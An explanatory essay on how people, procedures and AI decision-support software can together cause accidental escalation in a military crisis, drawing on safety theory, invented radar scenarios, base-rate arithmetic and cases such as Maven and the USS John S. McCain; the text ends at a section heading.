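# How people, procedures and AI tools can together cause accidental escalation in a crisis

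## What is accidental escalation, and what counts as a malfunction?

Accidental escalation is a rise in the scope or violence of a conflict that no responsible leader intended. The idea comes from strategic studies, where Cold War writers worried that a skirmish or a false alarm might end in nuclear war. It has drawn new attention since armed forces began using artificial intelligence in their headquarters, often as software that sorts information and suggests actions to people. In 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a flawed, AI-assisted intelligence report, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

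*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), written for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Later writers have often reused this definition. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) repeats it and adds the usual forms: a conflict can spread to new places, take on larger aims, grow more violent, or bring in more destructive weapons.

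The threshold in this definition exists only in the minds of the participants. A single flight across a border may cross it even if a month of heavier shelling along the same front did not. The definition fits gradual escalation less well. In the Second World War, the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked Japan's economy, though no single sinking altered the terms of the war. The RAND study counts that as escalation too. It is therefore safer to count both a rise in scope or violence, however gradual, and the crossing of a line that one side considers important, even if hardly anyone gets hurt.

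### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental

Escalation is deliberate when leaders know that a step crosses a line and take it because they expect to gain. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. Escalation is inadvertent when leaders act intentionally but do not see the line. In 1950, for example, as United Nations forces drove into North Korea, Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but the signal was too subtle, and Beijing did not realise that the Americans had missed it.

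Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, developed the theory of inadvertent escalation in the 1980s by studying the military plans of the time. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. NATO's planners could regard these attacks as ordinary wartime tasks, but Soviet leaders, losing their warning radars and their means of retaliation at the same time, might have taken them for the start of a nuclear first strike and used their own nuclear weapons while they still could. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) treats this pressure as something that naturally accompanies conventional war, not as a "mindless accident" or the result of a preference for nuclear use. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) summarises the causes Posen found: the security dilemma, in which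 one state's defensive preparations frighten another; the fog of war, or confusion about what is happening; and military doctrines that favour the offensive.

In the RAND scheme, accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in charge intended. A crew may bomb the wrong target after a navigation error, a machine may fail, or someone may misidentify what they are shooting at. The category also includes deliberate acts by soldiers that their leaders never wanted, whether because the orders were unclear, because the soldiers ignored them, or because the forces were following a routine their leaders did not know about. RAND lists the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib for this reason. The guards acted deliberately, but the abuse increased resistance to the American occupation of Iraq, a result no one in Washington intended.

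Real crises mix these types, so the label "accidental" describes a single step better than a whole war. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

Writers disagree about where "inadvertent" escalation ends and "accidental" escalation begins. Suppose recognition software labels a fishing boat as a missile boat, and a commander who believes the label orders an attack. RAND would call this accidental, since its examples include attacks on misidentified targets. Hoffman and Kim, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reserve "accidental" for system failures that cascade out of offensive operations, and they put bad information from an AI system under "inadvertent". Chernavskikh and Palayer,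 writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), call escalation accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions, which would include the attack on the fishing boat. Johnson groups both types as "unintentional", along with "catalytic" escalation, which a third party sets off, and warns that the categories overlap. Others use only one of the terms. The think tank CNAS (2021) uses "inadvertent war" for the kind of war that every country has an interest in preventing, and the digital-rights group EFF uses "accidental escalation" for what growing automation of weapons and command systems might cause.

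Here, accidental escalation means any escalation that no responsible leader set out to cause. It includes inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line the actor did not know the other side held. The attack on the fishing boat therefore counts as accidental however we interpret it, and we can ask how it happened without first settling what the commander was thinking.

Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, because few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair caution against assuming that wars start without anyone deciding to fight, but it shows little about how often crises have grown worse by accident. Escalation can stop well short of war, and a leader can authorise every step without intending the outcome. The essay itself accepts that provocative incidents can escalate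 a crisis.

### What AI does in a headquarters

A military headquarters receives more radar tracks, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and patrol reports than its staff can review, and someone has to work out from them what is happening and decide what to do. An AI decision support system is software that helps with this work while a person still makes the decisions. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares these systems to navigation apps, which suggest a route and warn of traffic jams while the driver controls the car.

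SIPRI sorts the functions into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. Descriptive software organises what sensors and other sources have collected, predictive software estimates what may happen next, and prescriptive software recommends a course of action. An officer still has most of the thinking to do when the screen only classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, but very little when it gives an 85% probability of an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery.

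*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example. Analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in an area. It combines, or "fuses", intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and local people's posts about unusual military movement. It produces a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The revised plan involves a bomb with a larger blast, so an officer, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians. People make every choice in this example, mostly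 from options the software generated.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI decision support. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, find that interest is strongest at the operational level, where commanders must quickly combine a lot of information to make life-and-death decisions. In one early experiment cited in the ICRC report, the time needed for a planning task fell from 16 hours to 20 minutes. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise intelligence is also using it as decision support, even if it wasn't built for that purpose. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million American defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, within five months.

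None of this software fires weapons. Under the definition the ICRC uses, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The same recognition program could be part of an autonomous weapon or of a system in which a person decides whether to fire after the program gives its output. When one program combines many steps of analysis that different people used to carry out, that person may be left only to approve or reject the result.

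### One radar, three bad days

An operator is the person who works the equipment and reads its output. A standing procedure is a written instruction for a recurring situation, which staff follow without asking anyone first. Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. A socio-technical system is the combination of people, organisation, rules and machines, whose behaviour depends on how they interact. According to the RAND study, American forces in the Cuban missile crisis ran some operations by standard procedures that national leaders were unfamiliar with. Someone who looked only at the equipment, or only at the leaders, would have missed the danger.

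In an invented example, a radar station stands on the coast of a strait, with a hostile neighbour on the far shore. Software attached to the radar labels each aircraft as civilian or military. In acceptance tests it labelled one civilian aircraft in 200 as military, and the air force knew this when it bought the software. Under a standing procedure, the duty officer must send up two fighters whenever a military aircraft comes within 50 kilometres of the coast.

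On Monday a fault develops in the radar's receiver, whose specification allows an error of 100 metres. A military transport flying its usual route 90 kilometres out appears on the screen at 40 kilometres, and the fighters take off. A technician finds the fault and replaces the part. This is a malfunction because a part failed to do what it was specified to do.

On Tuesday all the equipment works. The software labels a civilian turboprop near the coast as military, and the fighters take off again. The technician runs every test and finds no fault, because the air force bought the software knowing that it mislabels one civilian aircraft in 200. This is an expected error, a wrong output of a kind and frequency already known for the tool. Such errors can happen often. If 400 civilian flights pass the station each day, the software will mislabel about two of them daily, or 14 a week. If only one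 military aircraft passes in the same week and the software labels it correctly, 14 of the 15 "military" labels are false, even though the software is right about 99.5% of civilian aircraft.

On Wednesday the neighbour's weekly patrol flight comes up the strait on its normal path, and the software correctly labels it as military. But the duty officer is new, takes "military" to mean "attacking", and reports a raid. The output is correct, but a person has misread it. The officer could also have read the label correctly and still acted wrongly on it, for instance by sending fighters to intercept the patrol, as the procedure requires. The neighbour had warned the foreign ministry that it would treat an interception as a hostile act, but no one had told the station.

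To the neighbour's commanders, the three days look much the same, because fighters came up over the strait each time. The commanders cannot tell whether the cause was a bad receiver, a bad label or a nervous officer, and they will respond to the fighters. The cause matters to the side that launched them because it determines the fix. Replacing a part solves Monday's problem but not Tuesday's, which calls for a second source of information before anyone takes off, or for a procedure that does not allow a fighter launch based on one label. Automation bias, people's habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, makes this harder than it sounds.

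### Is a wrong answer a malfunction?

People will disagree about whether the machine malfunctioned on Tuesday. The duty officer would say it did, because its job was to tell warplanes from airliners and it got one wrong. Many experts talk this way too. Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief classes wrong outputs as "failures", and another CSET brief, on AI accidents, uses "malfunctions" as its general word for what goes wrong with machine learning. Other writers separate wrong outputs from malfunctions. SIPRI lists malfunctions apart from design flaws and the unintended effects of biased data, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways hold that the ways advanced AI tools can fail differ in kind from ordinary software defects.

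The technical reason for separating them is how the tools work. The ICRC report describes a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It applies a fixed formula, so the same inputs always produce the same answer, and if the answer is wrong, someone can look for the faulty rule or input. A machine-learning system instead identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. Some objects will match that should not, even when nothing is broken, so a technician would find nothing to repair in Tuesday's software. Hoffman and Kim state that nobody can guarantee a correct answer from a probabilistic system, and that attempts to make one more robust tend to ease one problem but may worsen another.

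The narrow meaning of "malfunction" is more useful here. If every wrong answer were a malfunction, an inquiry into what happened on Tuesday could stop at the software without asking who accepted its error rate or who wrote a procedure for launching fighters on the basis of a single label. The duty officer's complaint is still reasonable, since a manufacturer could write a specification so loose that its product never malfunctions. But then the fault lies in the specification, and the people who wrote it and signed for it are responsible.

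Some errors are neither expected errors nor malfunctions. The ICRC report warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no one could have anticipated in testing. Such a failure is hardly expected, and if the specification doesn't cover it, it is not strictly a malfunction either. Chatbot errors are especially hard to classify. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* opens with the remark that all users of AI know it tends to produce false results from time to time, so this kind of error is familiar. But an analyst may not know how often it happens on a particular task, such as reading a ship's cargo manifest. "Expected error" is therefore a slightly loose term for it, but more accurate than "malfunction".

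## How can a crisis escalate when every part works as intended?

A false label at one radar station does limited harm until people elsewhere act on it. Most of them never see the radar screen. A typical sequence has six steps: an ambiguous signal, an AI output, an analyst's report, a commander's decision, a procedure that the decision triggers, and the adversary's response.

Suppose that on Thursday, the two countries are quarrelling over an island. After dark, a civilian cargo plane near the station on the strait descends and turns towards the coast to avoid a thunderstorm. A bomber might fly the same way, so the signal is ambiguous. The software labels the plane as military, the same expected error as on Tuesday. An analyst at headquarters, who has forty other reports to condense, writes "military aircraft approaching the coast at low altitude". This is a fair summary of the screen, but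 readers can no longer tell that the word "military" came from a software label with a known error rate.

The commander has eight minutes before the plane could reach the naval base, and picks what looks like the mildest response, raising the alert by one level. This triggers a standing procedure that the navy wrote years ago to protect the fleet from surprise attack. The missile batteries switch on their targeting radars and the warships leave harbour. The neighbour's officers know nothing about the cargo plane. In the middle of a dispute, they detect a fleet putting to sea at night with missile radars switched on behind it. They raise their own alert, which triggers a standing procedure on their side.

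Everyone in this example could defend their conduct before an inquiry. But the meaning of the signal changed each time somebody passed it on. People first took a plane with an uncertain label to be a military aircraft, then saw it as a reason to protect the fleet, and finally the neighbour took the response as evidence of a coming attack. The commander may not have known everything the new alert level involved.

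Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, describes the middle of this route in a modern headquarters. Software that combines intelligence from many sources classifies unclear sensor data as hostile movement. The classification appears on a display shared by several levels of command, and staff start working from it before anyone has explored other explanations. A commander who is short of time may then check that a recommendation followed the correct procedure without asking again whether it is right, especially if the software has a good record. Vuletić's account of how these steps could connect is theoretical. It uses no cases or data, so it doesn't show how often they do.

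### Complexity and coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents of this kind "normal" in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He meant that such accidents are inherent in certain systems, though they may be very rare.

Two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make system accidents more likely. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and that operators cannot follow as events unfold. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, quotes Perrow's description of tightly coupled items as having "no slack or buffer or give" between them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague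 can take the class or the class can wait a week. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on aviation, points out that the two properties do not produce an accident by themselves. Some event still has to trigger the accident, though that event may be as ordinary as a thunderstorm.

On Thursday the complexity came from the interaction of a storm, a dispute, an error rate and a fleet procedure. Four different groups were responsible for these, and nobody had considered them together. The coupling came from the eight minutes and the rule that ships sail as soon as the alert rises. If the ships had needed six hours to sail, the cargo plane would have landed at the civilian airport long before any of them left harbour, and the false label would have led only to a log entry.

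Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central authority, because small mishaps spread fast and someone has to give orders that everyone follows. If the system is also complex, it needs local authority too, because only people close to the equipment understand what it is doing. In a crisis, the duty officer at the station can look at the weather, but only leaders in the capital know what the neighbour has threatened to do, and they may not have time to talk to each other.

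Maas argues that AI systems are especially prone to normal accidents. Many are opaque even to their makers, and they often work faster than a supervisor can follow. Opacity also makes near misses hard to recognise, so an organisation may get few warnings before a serious failure. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy expect AI systems to become more tightly coupled as more algorithms interact directly with each other, and believe that a normal accident involving AI will eventually happen.

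Decision support fits the theory less easily than these arguments suggest, because people stand between the software and the weapons. Maas acknowledges that human involvement can be a fairly effective barrier. When a court uses a biased sentencing algorithm, for example, the process is slow enough to give staff a chance to notice the error. Maas expects this protection to weaken in military competition, where data are poor, an opponent may supply deceptive inputs, and everyone wants to react faster. On this view, how tightly an AI tool is coupled to a war depends mostly on how long the people in between take and whether they use that time to check the tool's output.

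### Safety as control of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reached a similar starting point by studying industrial accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes one at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day a sensor signaled that oil was low in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But the reactor had just received catalyst, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

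More reliable parts would not have prevented this accident, because no part had failed. To Leveson, it shows that reliability and safety are different. An engineer can test a valve on its own to find out how reliably it meets its specification, but the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. Likewise, the labelling software on the strait has its own error rate, but whether it is safe depends on what the air force and the navy do with its labels.

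Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. The designers of a system first state what must never happen, and these statements are its safety constraints. People, rules and machines at every level, from the operator to the legislature, then have to enforce the constraints, which requires feedback on what is happening. An accident means that something in this structure did not enforce a constraint. For the strait, a sensible constraint would be that no move visible to the neighbour may follow from a single unconfirmed label, but nobody there was enforcing it. The air force was responsible for the label and the navy for the ships, and the commander could not have learned within eight minutes that the plane was a regular cargo flight.

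This approach also changes what an inquiry looks for. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" for the Rozo radio beacon and the flight computer chose a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson lists seven explanations, among them the pilot's haste, charts that did not match the computer's database, gaps in training and the lack of an international standard. Each is plausible, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at whichever comes first. Sometimes the conditions for an accident build for years. Before the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, the chemical plant cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff in a series of separate decisions, until almost any slip could have caused a catastrophe. Similarly, if the cargo plane had not set off the alert on the strait, a later flight might have.

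Leveson's model guides an investigation better than it predicts which crisis will get out of hand, because one can describe almost any accident afterwards as a lack of control. It also fits an international crisis less neatly than a chemical plant. A plant's managers have regulators above them, but two hostile states have no common superior who could enforce a constraint on both.

Perrow's theory has not predicted accidents well. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, and manufacturing among the least. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. They also quote Perrow admitting that he may have judged the coupling of some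 industries partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

They propose examining each design instead of rating whole industries. Air traffic control, for example, could easily be tightly coupled, but its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Engineers can loosen a military warning system in the same way, though loose designs are often less efficient. On this account, armed forces choose how tightly coupled their systems are when they decide how much delay to tolerate.

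### Three illustrative calculations

Some of the danger comes from arithmetic and would remain even if everyone were calm and well trained. The three calculations below show how, using invented numbers.

**(a) An alarm about a rare event.** A warning system is designed to detect preparations for an attack. In any given week, the chance that an attack is being prepared is 1 in 1,000. The system raises an alarm 99% of the time when an attack is being prepared and 1% of the time when none is. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that an attack is being prepared?

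Imagine 100,000 such weeks. An attack is under preparation in 100 of them, and the system catches 99. In the other 99,900 weeks it gives 999 false alarms. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, so

P(attack | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 9%, about ninetyfold, so a commander would be wrong to ignore it. But a commander who takes "99% accurate" to mean a 99% chance of attack will be about 90 percentage points too confident. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody knows in a real crisis. If it were 1 in 20, the same alarm would raise it to about 84%. Two officers who assume different starting probabilities can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm without either making a logical error.

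**(b) False confirmation.** Ten minutes later a second report also points to an attack. If it came from an independent system of the same quality, the probability of an attack would rise to about 91%, because that system would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones.

Now suppose that the second report comes from another agency but rests on the same satellite image and the same software label. It would have arrived whether or not the attack was real, so the probability is still 9%. A commander who treats the two reports as independent goes from "probably a false alarm" to "almost certainly an attack" without any new information. Partial overlap is common. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms because both learned from similar data, the probability is about 16%.

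Engineers have met the same problem with backup parts. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup O-ring behind each main seal in its booster joints. In 1986 the failure of one ring led to the failure of the other, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather, as Leveson and colleagues recount. Intelligence staff can guard against this problem only if each report carries its provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what people or programs did to it. The analyst's one-line summary on Thursday left out that record.

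**(c) Mutual alerts.** Two rivals watch each other, and each sets its alert at 1.1 times the level it sees on the other side. One country goes to level 1 for some trivial reason. The neighbour answers with 1.1 and the first country with 1.21, which completes one full round. After five full rounds, or ten answers, the level is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

If each side answers with 0.9 times the other's level, the same starting level falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In the rising case, neither government wants a confrontation, only to be slightly readier than the other. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 might depend on how a procedure is worded.

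Whether tension rises or falls depends on the product of the two sides' factors. If one side answers with 1.1 and the other with 0.9, the product is 0.99 and the tension slowly fades, so one sufficiently cautious side can stop the spiral alone. The formula does not include speed, but speed determines how long people have to notice what is happening. If both sides answer with 1.1, a level that starts at 1 passes 2 at the eighth answer. That takes four days if each answer takes twelve hours, but only an hour and twenty minutes if each takes ten minutes. Real governments do not follow a fixed multiplier and might stop suddenly or jump several levels at once.

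A fast version of this loop has occurred in financial markets. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9% within minutes. A large sale of futures contracts started it, trading algorithms passed the falling contracts rapidly back and forth, and human investors who saw prices drop made it worse by selling too. Selling was reasonable for each of them, but the combined effect was ruinous. The comparison has limits, since trading programs place their own orders and decision support software does not fire weapons. But the human traders did not slow the loop in 2010, and the stock exchange had a central authority that could suspend trading for everyone, which two armies lack.

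### Does AI give leaders more time or less?

There is a serious case that software that speeds up analysis will calm crises by giving overloaded staff more time to think. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software reverses those shares, an analyst on the strait might find the cargo plane's flight plan within two minutes and cancel the alert. Better surveillance can also show that an opponent is not preparing to attack, and people with less to do at once should make fewer mistakes.

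Brown, Gould and Hamilton note that armed forces have traditionally gained speed by writing rigid plans in advance, but these plans go out of date. They say software that adapts its suggestions to what the enemy does could spare leaders from having to choose between an outdated plan and no plan.

The opposing argument accepts that AI saves time but holds that competition between rivals can use up the time saved. Suppose a government expects 30 minutes between a warning and the last moment to respond, and its staff need 20 of them for analysis. The leaders have ten minutes left to think. AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, which leaves them 28. But the rival has bought similar software and may now strike sooner. If that cuts the time to respond from 30 minutes to five, the leaders have three minutes to think, fewer than before either side bought anything. Both sides would be better off if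 they used the saved time for checking, but each has a reason to use it to act first. Brown, Gould and Hamilton compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose sensibly for themselves end up with a worse result than if they had cooperated. They imagine a system that warns of Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan and proposes several defences, with minutes to choose. The commander would hardly have time to verify the warning and might simply rely on it.

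The best public figures on military speed come from the Maven Smart System, the American software that grew out of Project Maven. It gathers sensor data on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or guns could strike them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000, a hundredfold saving in staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same research for a hundredfold saving in time, which is a different claim. Other accounts do describe a saving in time, though less precisely. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, as saying that in an exercise, the time one cell took from detecting a target to engaging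 it fell from hours to minutes.

Army leaders' stated goal is for units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to either choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split the work evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. Language models may multiply that by another five, which gives the 5,000 targets a day cited by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. That figure calls for some caution, because CSIS and Hvylya both take it from the reporting of one journalist, Katrina Manson, and CSIS traces it to an anonymous official. The two publications therefore count as one report in the sense of calculation (b). After three weeks, the pace of actual strikes had settled at 300 to 500 targets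 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which adds that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir, the software's maker, would comment on Maven's performance.

All these numbers measure how fast a force can find and strike targets in a war that has already begun. They don't measure how long leaders think before starting one, or how often the targets were correct. They matter for a crisis mainly because of what the other side can infer from them. If a government knows its missiles could be attacked within minutes of being detected, it has less time to wait and see. Posen described this pressure for Soviet submarines and radars. One side's faster targeting therefore shortens the other side's decision time, whether or not it changes its own.

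Maven has also tightened the coupling in a more literal sense. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in 2026 that targeting used to run through eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand, and that it now happens in one. The old process was slow and, as Probasco notes, left plenty of room for error, but each transfer by hand also gave someone a chance to look at the item and notice something odd. A force that removes those chances needs to add a deliberate check elsewhere.

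Extra speed seems most likely to calm a crisis when neither side fears a sudden attack, as in a dispute over fishing rights that unfolds over weeks. The competitive argument is stronger when each side has valuable weapons that the other could destroy first. This judgement rests on reasoning about incentives, because no published study has measured how real leaders used the time AI saved them.

### Organisations that rarely fail

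Some organisations look like counterexamples to the claim that complex and tightly coupled systems are bound to have accidents. From the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other American researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and found very few serious accidents in work where they seemed likely. These "high reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, keep watching how the work is going, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Front-line staff may bend a foolish rule when safety requires it. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from this school, describes organisations that switch between structures of authority for normal times, busy times and emergencies, which would partly solve Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge.

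A crew with these habits might well have stopped the chain of events on the strait. An experienced duty officer would have remembered the storm, distrusted a label that matched too neatly what people feared that day, and telephoned the civilian controllers before passing the label on. High reliability research gives good reason to think accidents are less inevitable than Perrow believed.

The carrier research is weaker evidence about crises than it appears. Leveson and colleagues point out that the carriers were on peacetime operations when the researchers came aboard, and that the crews had many ways to delay or divert an aircraft. Air traffic control also has built-in slack, as described above. So the researchers had mostly found safe organisations in loosely coupled systems, which Perrow's theory allows for. Two years after that critique, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability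 Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) still held that the findings were of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

High reliability also takes years of practice with stable equipment, and Maven is spreading too fast for that. The U.S. Army was preparing an eight-hour course for its operators in early 2026, and the instructor in charge of the training plan said training had to be as quick as possible because the system was being fielded so fast. Palantir told CSIS that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. If so, at least half of the users have always had less than six months' experience with the system. An eight-hour course can teach soldiers the controls, but it can hardly teach them how the software tends to go wrong in fog or in a dispute over an island.

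A carrier crew also practises the same landings thousands of times and learns from each near miss, but crises between major powers are rare and no two are alike. Part of the loop also runs through the rival's headquarters, where a side's own safety culture has no influence, so even an excellent crisis team controls only its own side's multiplier in calculation (c).

### The distance between developers and users

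Perrow and the high reliability researchers both concentrate on the organisation that operates the equipment. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that the most important decisions come years earlier, when a contractor designs the software and the people who will use it have little say. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

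The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and soldiers try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Displays are confusing because nobody who had used such a system under fire helped design them. Developers miss dangerous conditions of use because they do not know how soldiers will really work. And when testers find a hazard, it is often too late to redesign the system, so the armed forces field it anyway and leave the crew to cope. Ding finds this pattern behind two accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

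The best test of the rival theories is the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew and reported that the navigation software had performed without fault. The software had not malfunctioned in the narrow sense, but in backup mode it let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they lost track of who controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists while modernising the system. When it later asked the crews of its ships, they overwhelmingly wanted the throttles back.

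The ship's captain had become used to running the system in backup mode, partly because some of the automated functions had made no sense to him in sea trials. High reliability researchers usually think the freedom to work around procedures makes operations safer, but here it removed safeguards. The case does not wholly favour Ding's argument, because other conditions fit the older theories fairly well. Federal investigators found the bridge crew acutely fatigued, training on the system was poor, and the strait was one of the busiest in the world.

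Ding's contrasting example is the Kabul airlift of August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which builds programs in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the developers repaired it within 12 hours while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. More than 120,000 people left Kabul by air. Ding acknowledges that this is only one success, and that a software error in this mission would probably have led to a badly planned flight rather than a battle. All four cases are American, and each accident had several overlapping causes. The cases make it plausible that distance between developers and users raises the risk of accidents, but they don't show by how much.

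Maven is another test case, because its developers did much of what Ding recommends. Probasco describes how they worked beside soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. When the soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it. A system developed this way should have fewer confusing screens than the *McCain* did.

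It could still contribute to a crisis like the one on the strait. Developers who listen closely to users will build what the users ask for, and the general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Soldiers can report a wrong label or a confusing menu, but they are unlikely to know that the neighbour regards warships leaving harbour at night as the start of an attack. Diplomats and intelligence officers know this, but they do not normally attend software exercises. Frequent updates also cause a smaller problem, because the error rate that a commander learned in spring may be wrong by autumn.

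## How do people treat machine advice under pressure?

On the strait, the software's false label became dangerous only because an analyst and then a commander accepted it. Armed forces usually respond to worries about such errors by keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before anyone carries it out. How well this protects against errors depends on what the person does when the machine is wrong, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s, often with pilots.

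### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong output, as the analyst did on Thursday by passing on the word "military". They make errors of omission when they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, if the software labelled a real bomber as an airliner, the duty officer would be making this error if he or she trusted the label and let the plane pass, despite seeing it fly very low without a flight plan.

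Partly automated cars have produced many errors of this kind. In 2016 Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, died in the collision. Weeks earlier, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, had written after a test drive that Autopilot made him so comfortable that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls.

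War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, distinguishes automation bias from cases in which software drops an option before the commander sees it. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. If the software has left out the right option, the commander cannot consider it, and scepticism about the software's recommendations won't help much because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

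The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. It often follows a visible failure, after which people may keep distrusting a system that is normally very good. At the radar station, 14 of the 15 "military" labels in a week were false, so a duty officer would be sensible to doubt the next one. That doubt becomes aversion if the officer then relies on a hunch that is wrong even more often.

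The same person can both accept wrong advice and reject right advice. An officer who accepts seven of the software's labels in ten at random will do both on the same shift. To reduce both errors, the officer has to tell right labels from wrong ones. Officers won't learn to do that from a general order to trust the software less, which may only replace one kind of error with the other.

People can make a crisis worse by trusting software that wrongly reports a threat (over-reliance) or by dismissing software that correctly reports none (aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, in their 2026 study of military cadets, count the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of aversion.

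### Why a more accurate tool can make people less careful

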